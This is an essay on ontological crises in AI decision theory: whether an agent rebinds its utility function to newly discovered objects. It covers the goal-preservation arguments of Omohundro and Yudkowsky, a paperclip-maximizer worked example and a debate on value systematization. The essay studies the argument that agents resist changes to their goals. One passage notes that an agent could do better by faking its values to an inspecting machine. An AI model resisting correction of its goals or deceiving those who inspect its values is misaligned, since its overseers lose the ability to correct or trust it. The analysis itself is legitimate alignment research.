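# Whether agents rebind their utility to objects they could not previously perceive or affect

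## Utility functions, world models and three kinds of rebinding

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a person or machine that acts to bring about outcomes it prefers. It chooses its actions using a picture of how the world works, and sometimes that picture is fundamentally wrong. Chemists worked with atoms for decades before anybody knew that atoms had nuclei, and nobody in the eighteenth century knew that radio waves existed or how to make them. Such a discovery changes what an agent believes, but its effect on the agent's goals is less obvious. The agent might begin to care about the new objects for their own sake, or it might treat them only as new tools and obstacles. Its old goal might also refer to things that the new picture describes quite differently or leaves out.

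Most writing on this problem comes from people who want to give artificial agents goals and worry that those goals will stop working as the agents learn more. Humans face a similar problem.

### What a utility function is, and what it runs on

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state or history of the world a real number, higher for what the agent prefers. *On Goal-Models*, an essay on how agents represent goals, describes the usual picture in much the same way. The standard toy case is the diamond maximizer, an imagined machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a wiki largely about the safety of advanced AI, uses diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond in a world is the number of carbon atoms covalently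 bonded to four other carbon atoms. A world with more such atoms gets a higher number, and nothing else about the world affects that number.

The numbers in a utility function have meaning only through the preferences they express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the numbers to words and the preferences to what the words mean. It relies on a classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, a utility function can represent them, and any two functions that do so differ only in their zero point and unit. Doubling every number and adding seven therefore leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

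To choose between actions, the agent combines its utilities with its beliefs. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that state if the agent does *a*, and U(*s*) is the state's utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The states in this formula are states of the agent's model. An agent has access to the universe only through its percepts, the inputs it receives through its sensors, so it can count carbon atoms only in its model. Arbital illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic machine whose model represents every atom by a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms to which it is bound. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. This rule is well defined as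 long as the model contains type-6 tokens.

Defining utility directly on percepts would remove the dependence on a model, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximizes the numbers that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc (2011) objects in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal. An AIXI that wanted pictures of diamonds could arrange for something to hold such pictures in front of its webcam. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) therefore defines utility on a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. The drawback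 is that whoever writes the utility function does not yet know what the model will contain.

### Changed behaviour and changed values

Something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it as a means to something else. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips. The machine may also set itself the goal of mining a lot of ore, but only because it needs the ore to make paperclips. An agent keeps an instrumental goal only while that goal serves a further one, so instrumental goals change often. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents generally have reason to protect their final goals from alteration, but will routinely change their subgoals as new information comes in.

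An agent's beliefs, actions and instrumental values can change while its terminal goal stays the same. Suppose a woman wants to send a friend 200 euros and has an account number, ending in 41, which she is 98 per cent sure is his. If the outcome in which he gets the money has a utility of 1 and the outcome in which he doesn't has a utility of 0, paying into that account has an expected utility of 0.98. Then the friend writes to say that the number ends in 14. She is now almost certain that the new account is his and the old one isn't, so she pays into the new one. The old account has lost its instrumental value for her, but the utilities of the two outcomes are still 1 and 0.

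Her values would have changed if she had read and believed the friend's message but paid the stranger anyway because she now preferred the stranger to have the money. In general, we can look for a change of values by holding beliefs fixed and checking whether choices still differ.

In a similar everyday example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching helps and adds it to her practice. They regard this ability to combine goals with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Experimenters test animals for it by moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, they take this as evidence that a goal rather than habit directs its behaviour. A change in an agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its values have changed, and in the maze it is evidence that the rat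 was pursuing the same thing throughout.

Beliefs and values are harder to separate than the bank case suggests. Petersen points to Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to prefer cheer to cash. One can say that Scrooge has new final values, or that he always wanted happiness and has found better means to it. Happiness is so vague an end that the choice of description hardly seems to matter. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports Vladimir Nesov's observation that preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit two probability functions, which can be mixed until it is unclear which of them represents belief. In an example from the diamond article on Arbital, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that thinks such universes possible and gives them all the same utility. If an agent's designers wrote its world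 model and its utility function as separate parts, one can at least inspect the two directly, and most of the discussion of ontology and value assumes an agent of that sort.

### New facts and new ontologies

The woman at the bank learned a new fact without needing any new concepts. Both account numbers were possible from the start, and she shifted probability from one to the other. A diamond maximizer that surveys a mountain and finds no carbon in it learns in the same way. In the formula above, P changes, but the list of states stays the same and U still applies to every state on it.

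An agent's ontology consists of the kinds of things and states in its model. An ontology shift replaces one ontology with another, as when atoms turn out to have parts. De Blanc calls the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function maps O₀ to the real numbers, so it is not well defined on O₁, a problem De Blanc named an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them at all. Until someone restates the goal in the new terms, the agent cannot compare one plan with another.

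Whether an ontology shift disrupts an agent's goal depends largely on the form in which the agent holds it. A table that assigns a number to each state fails as soon as the states change, but a counting rule can survive some changes. If the diamond maximizer discovers neutrinos, particles that pass through ordinary matter almost without effect, it must add a new kind of token to its model, but the type-6 tokens remain and it can count them as before. If it discovers nuclei and electrons, and rebuilds its model without any tokens for whole atoms, the rule has nothing left to count. The two cases are easy to confuse, but they raise different questions because only the second requires the agent to repair its goal.

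The distinction between learning a fact and changing an ontology also depends on how the agent is modeled. De Blanc himself suggests that one could combine all the candidate ontologies into a single large model and assign utilities to only some of its states. The crisis would then become a problem of generalization, in which the agent has to extend a partly specified utility function to the remaining states.

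Other writers have applied the idea beyond hand-built agents. A short encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, applies de Blanc's term to people and gives a believer's loss of faith in God as its example. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats ontological crises as part of a wider difficulty. An agent smaller than its world needs models at several levels, with tables and chairs at one and particles at another, and the levels do not line up perfectly. The diamond article on Arbital similarly argues that a realistic machine would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. Such a machine would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it overturned any physics, and a new representation can disconnect its goal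 from diamonds just as new physics can.

The word "rebinding" also comes from that article. According to the article, the intuitive answer is that a sensible agent that wanted diamonds and learned nuclear physics would update its model to treat carbon atoms as nuclei containing six protons, redefine carbon the same way in its old utility function, and keep making diamonds. The article calls the problem of specifying such an agent the utility rebinding problem, and adds that nobody has even a candidate formula. This is slightly overstated, since de Blanc had already proposed a method for small finite models, though he called it ad hoc and it does not scale.

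### Translation, extension and replacement

Broadly, rebinding means connecting a utility function to the terms of a new ontology. The word covers several different operations, so a claim such as "agents rebind their values when they discover new things" can be unremarkable for one operation and startling for another.

Translation is rebinding to a new description of the same things. For example, when a diamond maximizer discovers that carbon nuclei have six protons, it values the same matter as before but describes it differently. Its utility function is technically new, because it takes different inputs. The translation is good only if it preserves the agent's values, meaning that the agent still ranks any two outcomes the same way whenever it can describe both in the old and new vocabularies.

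In extension, the agent decides whether a category it already values covers new or borderline cases. Petersen asks whether staples, C-clamps, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that could never hold a sheet of paper would count for a machine that maximizes paperclips. The machine could have faced these questions from the start, because they arise from an incompletely specified goal and require no new physics. Other borderline cases arise only after a discovery. A diamond maximizer that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and people who value persons face the same question about chimpanzees when they learn what minds are made of. In all these cases the old category doesn't clearly settle the question, and the agent's decision will affect what it produces.

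In replacement, the agent comes to value new objects for themselves, though they are not instances of anything it valued before. For example, the diamond maximizer might discover dark matter and from then on rank worlds partly by how much dark matter they contain. Dark matter isn't carbon and doesn't resemble it, so the machine would have acquired a second terminal value.

*Extension & Universality* (2015) gives a statistical example in which replacement and ordinary improvement look nearly the same on paper. A statistician fits a model to data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. If she adds a new variable and the sum shrinks, the larger model is better by the same standard. But suppose she also changes the standard and minimizes the sum of squared errors plus the new variable's coefficient. The variable now has its own weight in her objective, and the model that is best by the new standard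 may do worse by the old one.

Even here, whether her terminal goal has changed depends on why she did it. Statisticians often add a penalty on the size of coefficients because it makes predictions on new data more accurate. If that was her reason, the penalty is a means to accuracy and her terminal goal hasn't changed. Similarly, a diamond maximizer that starts to hoard dark matter may have found a way to use it as fuel for making carbon, in which case dark matter has instrumental value, as ore and account numbers do. Replacement has taken place only if the machine would give up diamonds to get more dark matter without expecting to gain more diamonds later.

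### Why warmth should keep its value

People often resist translation, even though it seems routine. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives an invented example in which human beings value warmth terminally. They want the world outside them to be warm, just as people want their friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for being deceived about it. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. People picture tiny objects whizzing about, feel no warmth at the thought, and reject the theory, which the scientists later prove.

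The article recommends accepting that valuable things can have parts. The motion of the particles in a cup of hot water is heat, so a person who wanted heat has it. People might instead despair, concluding that there is no heat, only particles without any temperature of their own, and that fast particles merely fool the nerves in a fingertip.

According to the article, picturing heat as fast-moving particles stirs no emotion because emotions attach by themselves only to the mind's built-in way of representing the world. That representation treats warmth as a simple quality and doesn't include particle motion. The missing emotion reflects how emotions work and is not evidence that the motion lacks value. A sock is an easier case. Someone may insist that there is no sock, only threads woven into the shape of one, but nobody mourns the sock, because people can see directly that the threads are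 the sock. Making the same connection for heat takes some effort, and the article suggests deliberately imagining warmth whenever one imagines fast particles.

The despairing reaction also depends on an unstated premise. Physics establishes that the universe has no basic heat, meaning heat that does not consist of anything simpler. This justifies grief only with a further assumption, for instance that only basic heat can be valuable. No experiment supports such an assumption, because it is a claim about what to care about. It also seems odd, since it would make the worth of everything people love depend on whether the lowest level of physics happens to match the categories of the human brain.

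Arbital instead proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. For example, someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters will still prefer them after learning thermodynamics.

The article acknowledges that heat is an easy case for its argument. We can picture fast particles hitting slower ones and passing on their speed, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, or the molecules in an ice cube shaking until their bonds break. The connection between firing neurons and happiness is harder to trace, so being told to feel the same about both may seem like being asked to deceive oneself. The article holds that the argument still applies there. That seems logically right, though readers persuaded by the heat example may be responding partly to how easy it is to picture.

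The rule is harder to apply in other cases. Suppose people valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, warmth, and then learned from physics that the two have little in common. By default they would keep valuing both, now as two physically different kinds of warmth. But the discovery might give them a reason to feel differently about one of them. Translation then starts to become extension, because somebody has to decide what the old category was for.

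Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory on which the fluid was the good thing about warm objects. Since caloric does not exist, a literal-minded rescue would look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity, and transfer the value there. The rescue favored in the article drops the theory about the fluid and connects the original feeling for warmth to the motion of particles. This works because the feeling came before the mistake. A diamond maximizer has nothing earlier to return to, because the formula is its entire goal. It is closer to some aliens in the same article whose inborn sense of right and wrong consists in obeying an all-knowing Hive Queen, and who discover that she does not know everything. They might accept queens who know a great deal, or try to build a better one, and their old values do not determine which.

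The article presents its rule as a normative claim about how one should respond to a discovery, not as a prediction that anyone will respond that way. Three possible states of mind after the discovery about heat show why. A mind might be confused, still drawn to warmth but unsure whether warmth is real. It might have erased every feeling about warmth. Or it might value particle motion as it once valued warmth. The confused mind wants to resolve its confusion, and either of the other states would do that. A mind in either of those states has no wish to change. Since both are consistent, the demand for consistency cannot decide between them, and the article can only appeal to the intuitions of someone who is still confused about which resolution seems better. It acknowledges that this appeal is arguably circular, because the "should" in the rule is one of the concepts that may need rescuing.

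Humans have some protection here that an artificial agent may lack. A person who decides that warmth is an illusion cannot delete the feeling, and may change her mind one cold morning. A machine able to rewrite its own code could delete the term for warmth from its utility function, and would then have nothing left that could lead it to restore the term.

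## The argument that new objects leave an agent's values unchanged

There is a simple argument that an agent would not start to value the objects it found after discovering a hidden sector, a part of the world that previously had no effect on its percepts and that its actions could not affect. Even an agent that can rewrite its own utility function needs a reason to do so. The discovery might seem to supply one, since the agent might conclude that its old goal was too narrow.

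### The premises

The argument has no standard version. The one below combines parts that several writers have defended while discussing whether advanced machines would keep their goals.

1. The agent's utility depends on certain features of its model, such as how many paperclips the model contains.
2. When the agent considers a change to its utility function, it judges the change by the utility function it has now.
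3. The new objects do not have those features and do not affect anything that has them.

It follows that the agent would gain nothing by coming to value the new objects for themselves. If a paperclip maximizer began to value hidden-sector objects, it would not have more paperclips as a result, and it would have fewer if it then spent steel and energy on those objects. The objects can matter to it only as means, and only if they turn out to affect paperclips.

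One further assumption makes the reasoning precise: adopting a utility function changes the world only by changing what the agent does next. Let U be the present utility function and V a proposed one that also rewards hidden-sector objects. If the agent keeps U, it will take the action *a*ᵤ that has the highest expected U. If it adopts V, it will take the action *a*ᵥ that has the highest expected V. The agent compares these two futures by the only standard it has, which is U, and finds that

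Σ P(*s* | *a*ᵤ) × U(*s*) ≥ Σ P(*s* | *a*ᵥ) × U(*s*).

The left side can't be smaller, because *a*ᵤ is by definition the action with the highest expected U.

However, if the agent cannot produce hidden-sector objects, or can produce them without using any resources, then valuing them does not reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and U gives it no reason to reject V. So the argument works only if the new interest competes with the old one for something scarce. In practice, even a small chance of such competition later would be enough to give the agent a reason to keep U.

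Of the three kinds of rebinding, the argument rules out only replacement. A paperclip maximizer that learns nuclear physics may still have to translate its goal into the new vocabulary, and it has a reason under U to translate carefully, since a bad translation would leave it with fewer paperclips. This assumes that the agent can still apply U to the outcomes it is comparing. In an ontological crisis it can't, so the second premise gives it no guidance. The argument also leaves extension open, because the third premise can't be assessed for a new object if nobody can say whether that object counts as a paperclip.

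None of the premises is about perception. They apply equally to sand, which a paperclip maximizer has always been able to see and has never valued. The hidden sector being out of reach matters only indirectly, because designers who had never heard of it are unlikely to have written a utility function that refers to it. But they may have covered it without knowing. A machine that values living things wherever they are already values any organisms in the hidden sector, in the sense that its utility function gives a higher number to worlds that contain them. When it finds them, it learns where some living things are. An agent may therefore already value objects it could never perceive, so the third premise has to be checked case by case.

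### A thousand paperclips or two hundred

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has 1,000 units of energy and needs one unit to make a paperclip. It discovers a hidden sector where it could make up to 200 objects, using four units of energy for each. The objects are useless for making paperclips. The maximizer then considers adopting a utility function that gives one point for each paperclip and ten points for each hidden-sector object.

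Under the new function, a unit of energy would earn 2.5 points in the hidden sector and one point in the paperclip factory. The agent would therefore use 800 units on 200 objects and the remaining 200 on paperclips.

| Choice | Paperclips | Hidden-sector objects | Points under the present function | Points under the proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present function | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
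| Adopt the proposed function | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2,200 |

The agent's present utility prefers 1,000 paperclips to 200, so it declines.

The largest number in the table, 2,200, doesn't come from the function that the agent uses to decide. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't value points for their own sake. If it chose utility functions by the scores they assign, it could get far more than 2,200 by adopting a function that gives a billion points to every possible outcome and then doing nothing.

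The example also doesn't show that paperclips are better than hidden-sector objects. If the agent had started with the other utility function, it would have preferred 2,200 points to 1,000 and refused to give up its hidden-sector objects. The argument implies that each agent keeps the utility function it starts with.

Suppose instead that 25 of the new objects would halve the energy needed to make a paperclip, and that building them takes 100 units of energy in all. The agent could then turn its remaining 900 units into 1,800 paperclips, so it builds the 25 objects. It doesn't build a twenty-sixth, because that would use up energy it could turn into paperclips without further reducing the energy each one takes.

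The agent would have reason to study the hidden sector even before it knew of any use for it. Suppose a study uses 10 units and has a 2 per cent chance of revealing this method. If the study succeeds, the agent has 890 units left after building the objects and makes 1,780 paperclips. If the study fails, it makes 990. The expected number is 0.02 × 1,780 + 0.98 × 990, or about 1,006, slightly more than the 1,000 it would make without the study. The agent would abandon this interest in exotic physics if someone offered it a way to make paperclips with fewer units, so the interest is not a change of values, though an observer might mistake it for one.

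### Why an agent would judge by its present utility

Most of the published debate concerns the second premise. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems will generally try to preserve their utility functions. His example is an agent that loves books and could be altered to enjoy burning them. The agent would be content after the change, but it has to use its current values to decide whether to allow it, and those values give it a reason to refuse because it would destroy books it now wants to keep.

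An agent that plans ahead decides whether to change its utility function the same way it makes any other choice. It treats its future behaviour as one of the things its actions affect, and it wants that behaviour to serve its goals. Changing its utility function is one way to influence that behaviour, as is leaving itself a note.

Six years later, the physicist Max Tegmark questioned whether a machine would keep its goals as it came to understand the world and itself more deeply, partly because he doubted that the goals would stay well defined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had made a similar argument for goal preservation, replied by email, and Tegmark published the reply. It bears on what happens when an agent relies on a new kind of object for a long time. People who spend their lives earning money sometimes end up wanting money for its own sake, and one might expect a paperclip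 machine to come to value its hidden-sector tools in the same way.

Yudkowsky's answer uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers had it assign a default value to queens and to control of the centre when it evaluated a position. These values were useful summaries of what tends to win games, but the machine could still give up both its queen and the centre if that led to checkmate. On his account, an instrumental value is a belief about what will probably serve the agent's real goal, and a rational agent revises it like any other belief. Such an agent would follow a rule of thumb against its real goal only if it didn't know that the two conflicted. A paperclip machine of this kind would abandon its hidden-sector tools as soon as they stopped being useful, however long it had relied on them.

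In one sort of case, an agent can do better by its present utility function if it replaces that function. The proof above assumed that a utility function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can inspect the function, it also affects how they treat the agent. Suppose a second machine can read agents' code and will give its 5,000 units of energy only to agents that really value hidden-sector objects. By adopting the new function, the paperclip maximizer would have 6,000 units. It would use 800 on hidden-sector objects and make 5,200 paperclips with the rest, which is far better by its present standard than the 1,000 it would make otherwise.

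This would be genuine replacement, since the machine would from then on value hidden-sector objects for themselves. After enough bargains of this kind, paperclips might carry only a small part of the weight in its utility function. Omohundro allowed for such exceptions, for instance when an agent changes its goals to make a threat credible. The second premise still holds, since the agent judged the change by its present utility throughout. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises without the added assumption that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for what it values. The discovery doesn't cause the change in this example either, since the second machine could have demanded that the agent value sand instead.

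The bargain also depends on reliable inspection. A paperclip maximizer that could fake the new values would do better still by taking the 5,000 units and making 6,000 paperclips.

### The purpose of natural selection

Human beings look like a counterexample to goal preservation. Natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, but they became intelligent enough to understand this, and many now use contraception. It can seem that creatures who understand where their purposes came from are free to drop them, and that a clever enough machine would likewise drop the goal of making paperclips.

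Yudkowsky replied that people never had this purpose, so they could not have dropped it. Natural selection cannot foresee what its products will do. It produced creatures that wanted sex, and for most of history wanting sex led to children, but nobody's brain represented the goal of maximizing their genetic contribution to later generations. A couple who use contraception are acting on desires they do have. Calling reproduction their purpose treats natural selection as a designer with intentions, but the second premise concerns the goals an agent itself holds.

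A counterexample to that premise would be a woman who consciously wanted above all to leave as many copies of her genes as possible, then lost that wish after learning from evolutionary biology why she had it. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in the history of our species required anyone to reject a goal they had explicitly been pursuing.

He draws a parallel with self-improving machines. Each version acts on the utility function its predecessor gave it, without also using what the predecessor meant as a guide. So a machine can disregard its makers' intentions while its actual goal stays perfectly stable.

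I think the reply answers the objection, but it makes the conclusion less comforting than it may sound. The same story shows how easily a process that selects for one thing can produce agents that want another. Those agents would then preserve whatever goals they ended up with, which may not be the goals anyone intended. The reply also removes a counterexample without giving an example of an agent that kept its goals through a great change in its understanding.

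A related objection is that reflection would change the agent's values. A machine intelligent enough to master unknown physics would probably notice that its love of paperclips is an accident of how someone built it. But this is a fact about what caused its utility function, and the function counts only paperclips. Learning it would change the machine's goals only if the machine already cared about having goals with the right kind of history. Many people do care about that to some extent, which may be why the objection feels natural.

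### Agents that the argument does not describe

Yudkowsky's argument for value preservation applies in full only to an agent that has a coherent utility function and can predict precisely what a change to its own code would do. He argued that most AIs that don't destroy themselves will eventually reach this stage and settle into a stable set of coherent goals.

An agent may lack the coherence this argument requires. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a machine that begins as a collection of heuristics that modify one another, with no single present utility by which to judge a change. Suppose one heuristic favours making paperclips and another favours investigating whatever is unfamiliar. The discovery of a hidden sector would constantly trigger the second heuristic, which might gain influence at the expense of the first. Yudkowsky expected that whichever part first learned to reason about the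 consequences of changes to the code could take over the whole system. If so, a discovery made before the takeover could affect which values win, whereas after the takeover the system would treat the same discovery as new facts about how to achieve the values it already had.

An agent may also be coherent but bad at predicting itself. It might rewrite its planning software to run faster, expecting no effect on its goals, but accidentally turn a shortcut such as "build more hidden-sector tools" into a goal in its own right. It might not notice the mistake, since the altered agent would not object to its new goal.

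The premises fit people poorly. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that the elements of a single value are spread through the mind rather than contained in one piece of brain matter, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, without drawing her back into their old habits of being together. The feeling is part of the friendship, but it doesn't restore the rest by itself. If that is right, we can't simply list the features on which a person's utility depends, as the first premise requires, and it is unclear what would count as her present standard for judging a change. tsvibt asks whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking, and answers only "Maybe!"

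The second premise is also limited to changes that an agent considers and chooses. Someone else may alter a machine's goals, or further learning may alter them without the machine choosing the change. Competition can also change which goals are common in a population. If machines that value expansion for its own sake grow faster than machines that value paperclips, most machines may eventually value expansion, including expansion into the hidden sector, even if no individual machine's values changed. People who argue that advanced intelligence will outgrow stupid goals sometimes mean this kind of selection. It is compatible with the argument, which covers how one agent would decide and does not predict which agents will be common.

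### A gear that turns once a minute

An agent that judges changes by its present values might still find that those values favour change. The AI researcher Richard Ngo develops this possibility in *Value systematization*, an essay about how an agent's values might become more coherent. He defines systematization as learning to represent one's old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, and compares it to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data, an agent that systematizes its values balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving its existing values and goals.

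Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start out with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about total welfare. This one value covers many of the old intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflicted. It also has consequences that most people find hard to accept, and Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. Even within one person, the drive to systematize is stronger for some values than others, and hardly anyone feels a need to find a single principle behind their taste in food.

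Systematization can begin in one part of an agent. In *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo (writing as ricraz) describes ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, combining into a utilitarian part of the mind that pursues consequences much more single-mindedly than those concerns did.

In the comments under the essay, Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about the goals of AI systems, asked what would give the drive to systematize its power. It would have to be a value itself, and strong enough to outweigh whole groups of the values it was reorganizing. He offered a simpler explanation. We model the world at many levels, from individuals to countries. If you like Alice and Bob and often think about large groups, a rough summary such as "I like people" saves effort. An ideal agent would always remember that the summary is a tool and that it cares about Alice and Bob. Humans forget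 this, and the more often they reason at the higher level, the more they come to treat the summary as what they wanted all along.

Ngo objected that this picture leaves the lower level intact, whereas a new abstraction often changes how we understand the things beneath it. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they saw that this notion had never quite made sense. He thinks moral rules can have the same problem. Someone who holds two rules that sometimes conflict has no procedure for deciding between them, and may not be able to say what counts as lying. She can keep her rules and accept that they are often undefined, or simplify them, which may change them a great deal. He suggested that a capable mind would notice the parts of its thinking that don't make sense and want to repair them.

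Undefined cases may not need repair. Another participant asked why a person shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do. Someone else pointed out that she could add an exception for each conflict as it arises, as chess players learn when the usual value of a piece doesn't apply. Her values would then become better defined but more complicated, so the wish for definite answers can conflict with the wish for simplicity.

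Ruthenis thought Ngo was conflating the repair of faulty concepts with carrying a preference from one level of a sound model to another. To separate them, he imagined an agent that has a perfect model of the world from the start and cares only about Alice and Bob. It might work to improve the whole economy, because Alice and Bob live in it, but everyone else's welfare would remain a means to theirs. He also denied that conflicting rules leave a person without any procedure for choosing. He argued that people hesitate and then choose, and that one can model this as maximizing the sum of two utility functions. Ngo rejected this as a description of people who live by moral rules, because he thought their rules were underdefined. Many of them, he argued, would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one and would refuse to push a man in front of it, yet would deny that using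 a lever makes a moral difference.

Ngo also doubted that our feelings about individuals stay the same as we learn to think about groups, since students with strong political convictions often feel differently about friends who don't share them. Ruthenis conceded that people are messy and changed the example. Suppose you are studying an enormous machine and want one gear in it to turn once a minute. You want this for its own sake. Later you work out how the whole machine operates and what the gear contributes. Your understanding of how the gear itself moves was correct before and still is, so Ruthenis asked why you would now want anything different for it.

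Ngo listed some ways in which a value that concerns one gear might change. As the gear wears down, you may have to decide what makes it the same gear, and your answer will affect what you do. If you learn about relativity, you will find that "turning" and "minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference. Or you may realize that you had meant the gear that drives the piston all along, and had picked out the wrong one. He admitted that these cases were contrived, but so was the value itself. Almost everything humans value is more complicated, and leaves more room for change as one's model grows.

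None of this met the challenge as Ruthenis had intended it, because in each case some part of the original model had been wrong or incomplete. Picking out the wrong gear was a mistake of fact, like sending money to the wrong bank account. He restated his claim to say that you will never want to change a value if your model of the thing you value is right at the level at which you value it, and the value doesn't conflict with your other values. For example, learning which cells make up a friend's body or how her job affects society won't change your love for her unless you also have preferences about cells or society. He asked for a case in which a value became simpler without any correction to the model behind it.

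Ngo answered with a version of the piston example that involves no mistake. At first you value this particular gear. Then you come to value whichever gear moves the piston, and no longer mind if someone swaps the original for a copy. The gear has a role in the larger model that it didn't have in the smaller one, and you have come to care about the role more than the object. You might make this change for the sake of simplicity. If the gear repairs itself by constantly exchanging its atoms for new ones, there may be no clear line between this gear and another, while "the gear that moves the piston" remains easy to define. Ngo then agreed with Ruthenis's conditional claim. His own claim was that agents usually value simplicity, that they all have incomplete ontologies, and that such an agent will systematize if it wants well-defined preferences across many situations.

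In his reply, Ruthenis described the example differently. Humans can't inspect their values directly, so they have to guess at them. You assumed that you cared about this particular gear, but when somebody asked what you would want if the gears were swapped, your answer showed that you had probably cared about the gear's role all along. Only your opinion of your values changed. He accepted that a preference for simplicity could alter an agent's values, but only if it was strong enough to outweigh them, and he doubted that it is very strong in people. Someone may leave a difficult partner for one who is easier to get along with, but most changes in what people value aren't like that. He also pointed out that having no values at all would be simplest.

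Ruthenis and Ngo both accept that an agent has no reason to change a value that is correct and free of conflict, unless a separate preference for simplicity gives it one. They still disagree about how strong that preference usually is, and about how often people's models are good enough for the first point to apply. I think Ruthenis is right about the gear, but few human values resemble it, as Ngo argues.

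For the paperclip maximizer, a preference for simplicity would enter the calculation as a further term. Suppose the agent ranks futures by

number of paperclips + λ × simplicity of its utility function,

where λ says how many paperclips it would give up for one unit of simplicity. Adopting the liking for hidden-sector objects would cost it 800 paperclips. The agent would make the change only if the gain in simplicity, multiplied by λ, came to more than 800. In the example as it stands, there is no gain. A function that rewards paperclips and hidden-sector objects is more complicated than one that rewards paperclips alone, so the preference for simplicity is another reason to refuse.

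The need for well-defined preferences gives the agent no reason to change its utility function either. The old function already assigns equal utility to worlds that differ only in the hidden sector, and indifference between them is a well-defined preference.

The result could be different if the discovery supplied a concept that covered both old and new objects. Ngo observes that which values count as simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Suppose the new physics shows that paperclips and hidden-sector objects are both knots in a single field, and that "number of knots" is far easier to express in the new model than anything about bent wire and sheets of paper. A machine that cared enough about simplicity might then switch to counting knots, and so value hidden-sector objects for their own sake. If it cared about simplicity even more, it would adopt a function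 that gives every outcome the same number, and would no longer care about paperclips or knots.

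## When nothing in the new model matches the goal

An agent in an ontological crisis can't use its present utility function to decide whether to accept a change of goals. It can sometimes keep planning without resolving the crisis, though its plans may be very strange. De Blanc, by contrast, held that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can make any plans.

### An agent that cares about souls

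In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the essay that prompted Yudkowsky's email, Tegmark (2014) writes that a better understanding of the world might reveal an AI's old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". In his example, programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what it would do next, and suggests that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life might fail in the same way.

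He also points out that people become more intelligent as they grow up and often drop their childhood goals. This is weak evidence against the argument for goal preservation, because that argument assumes a settled utility function, which children don't have. The example about souls is more serious because the problem it describes could affect a perfectly coherent agent.

In that email, Yudkowsky accepted the example and made it more precise. Suppose the AI considers every universe that a computer program could describe, and gives more probability to the ones that are simple and fit its observations. Its utility function searches each universe, without error, for immortal souls and scores a universe higher when more of them fare well. The universes that best explain the AI's observations contain no souls, so every action gets the same score in them. But a few improbable universes contain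 souls that have left no trace in the AI's data. Yudkowsky thought nobody could say what the AI would do without knowing more about its design. One obvious possibility was that it would choose most of its actions for their effects on hidden souls in those improbable universes.

The utility function in Tegmark's example is the same before and after the discovery. The example shows that keeping a goal may be of little use to the people who chose it, not that the AI would give up its goal.

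The AI might not behave oddly at first. If souls exist despite all the evidence, encouraging church attendance may still be its best guess at how to help them. But any universe with souls that still fits the evidence must look, to every instrument, like one without them. The AI can therefore learn very little from observation about what helps a hidden soul, and it would have to rely mostly on its initial assumptions about which universes are simple.

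Tegmark replied that he meant discoveries that overturn an agent's whole worldview and show that its goal was confused beyond repair. He doubted that any behaviour would then count as a solution. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that even people have a general method for such cases.

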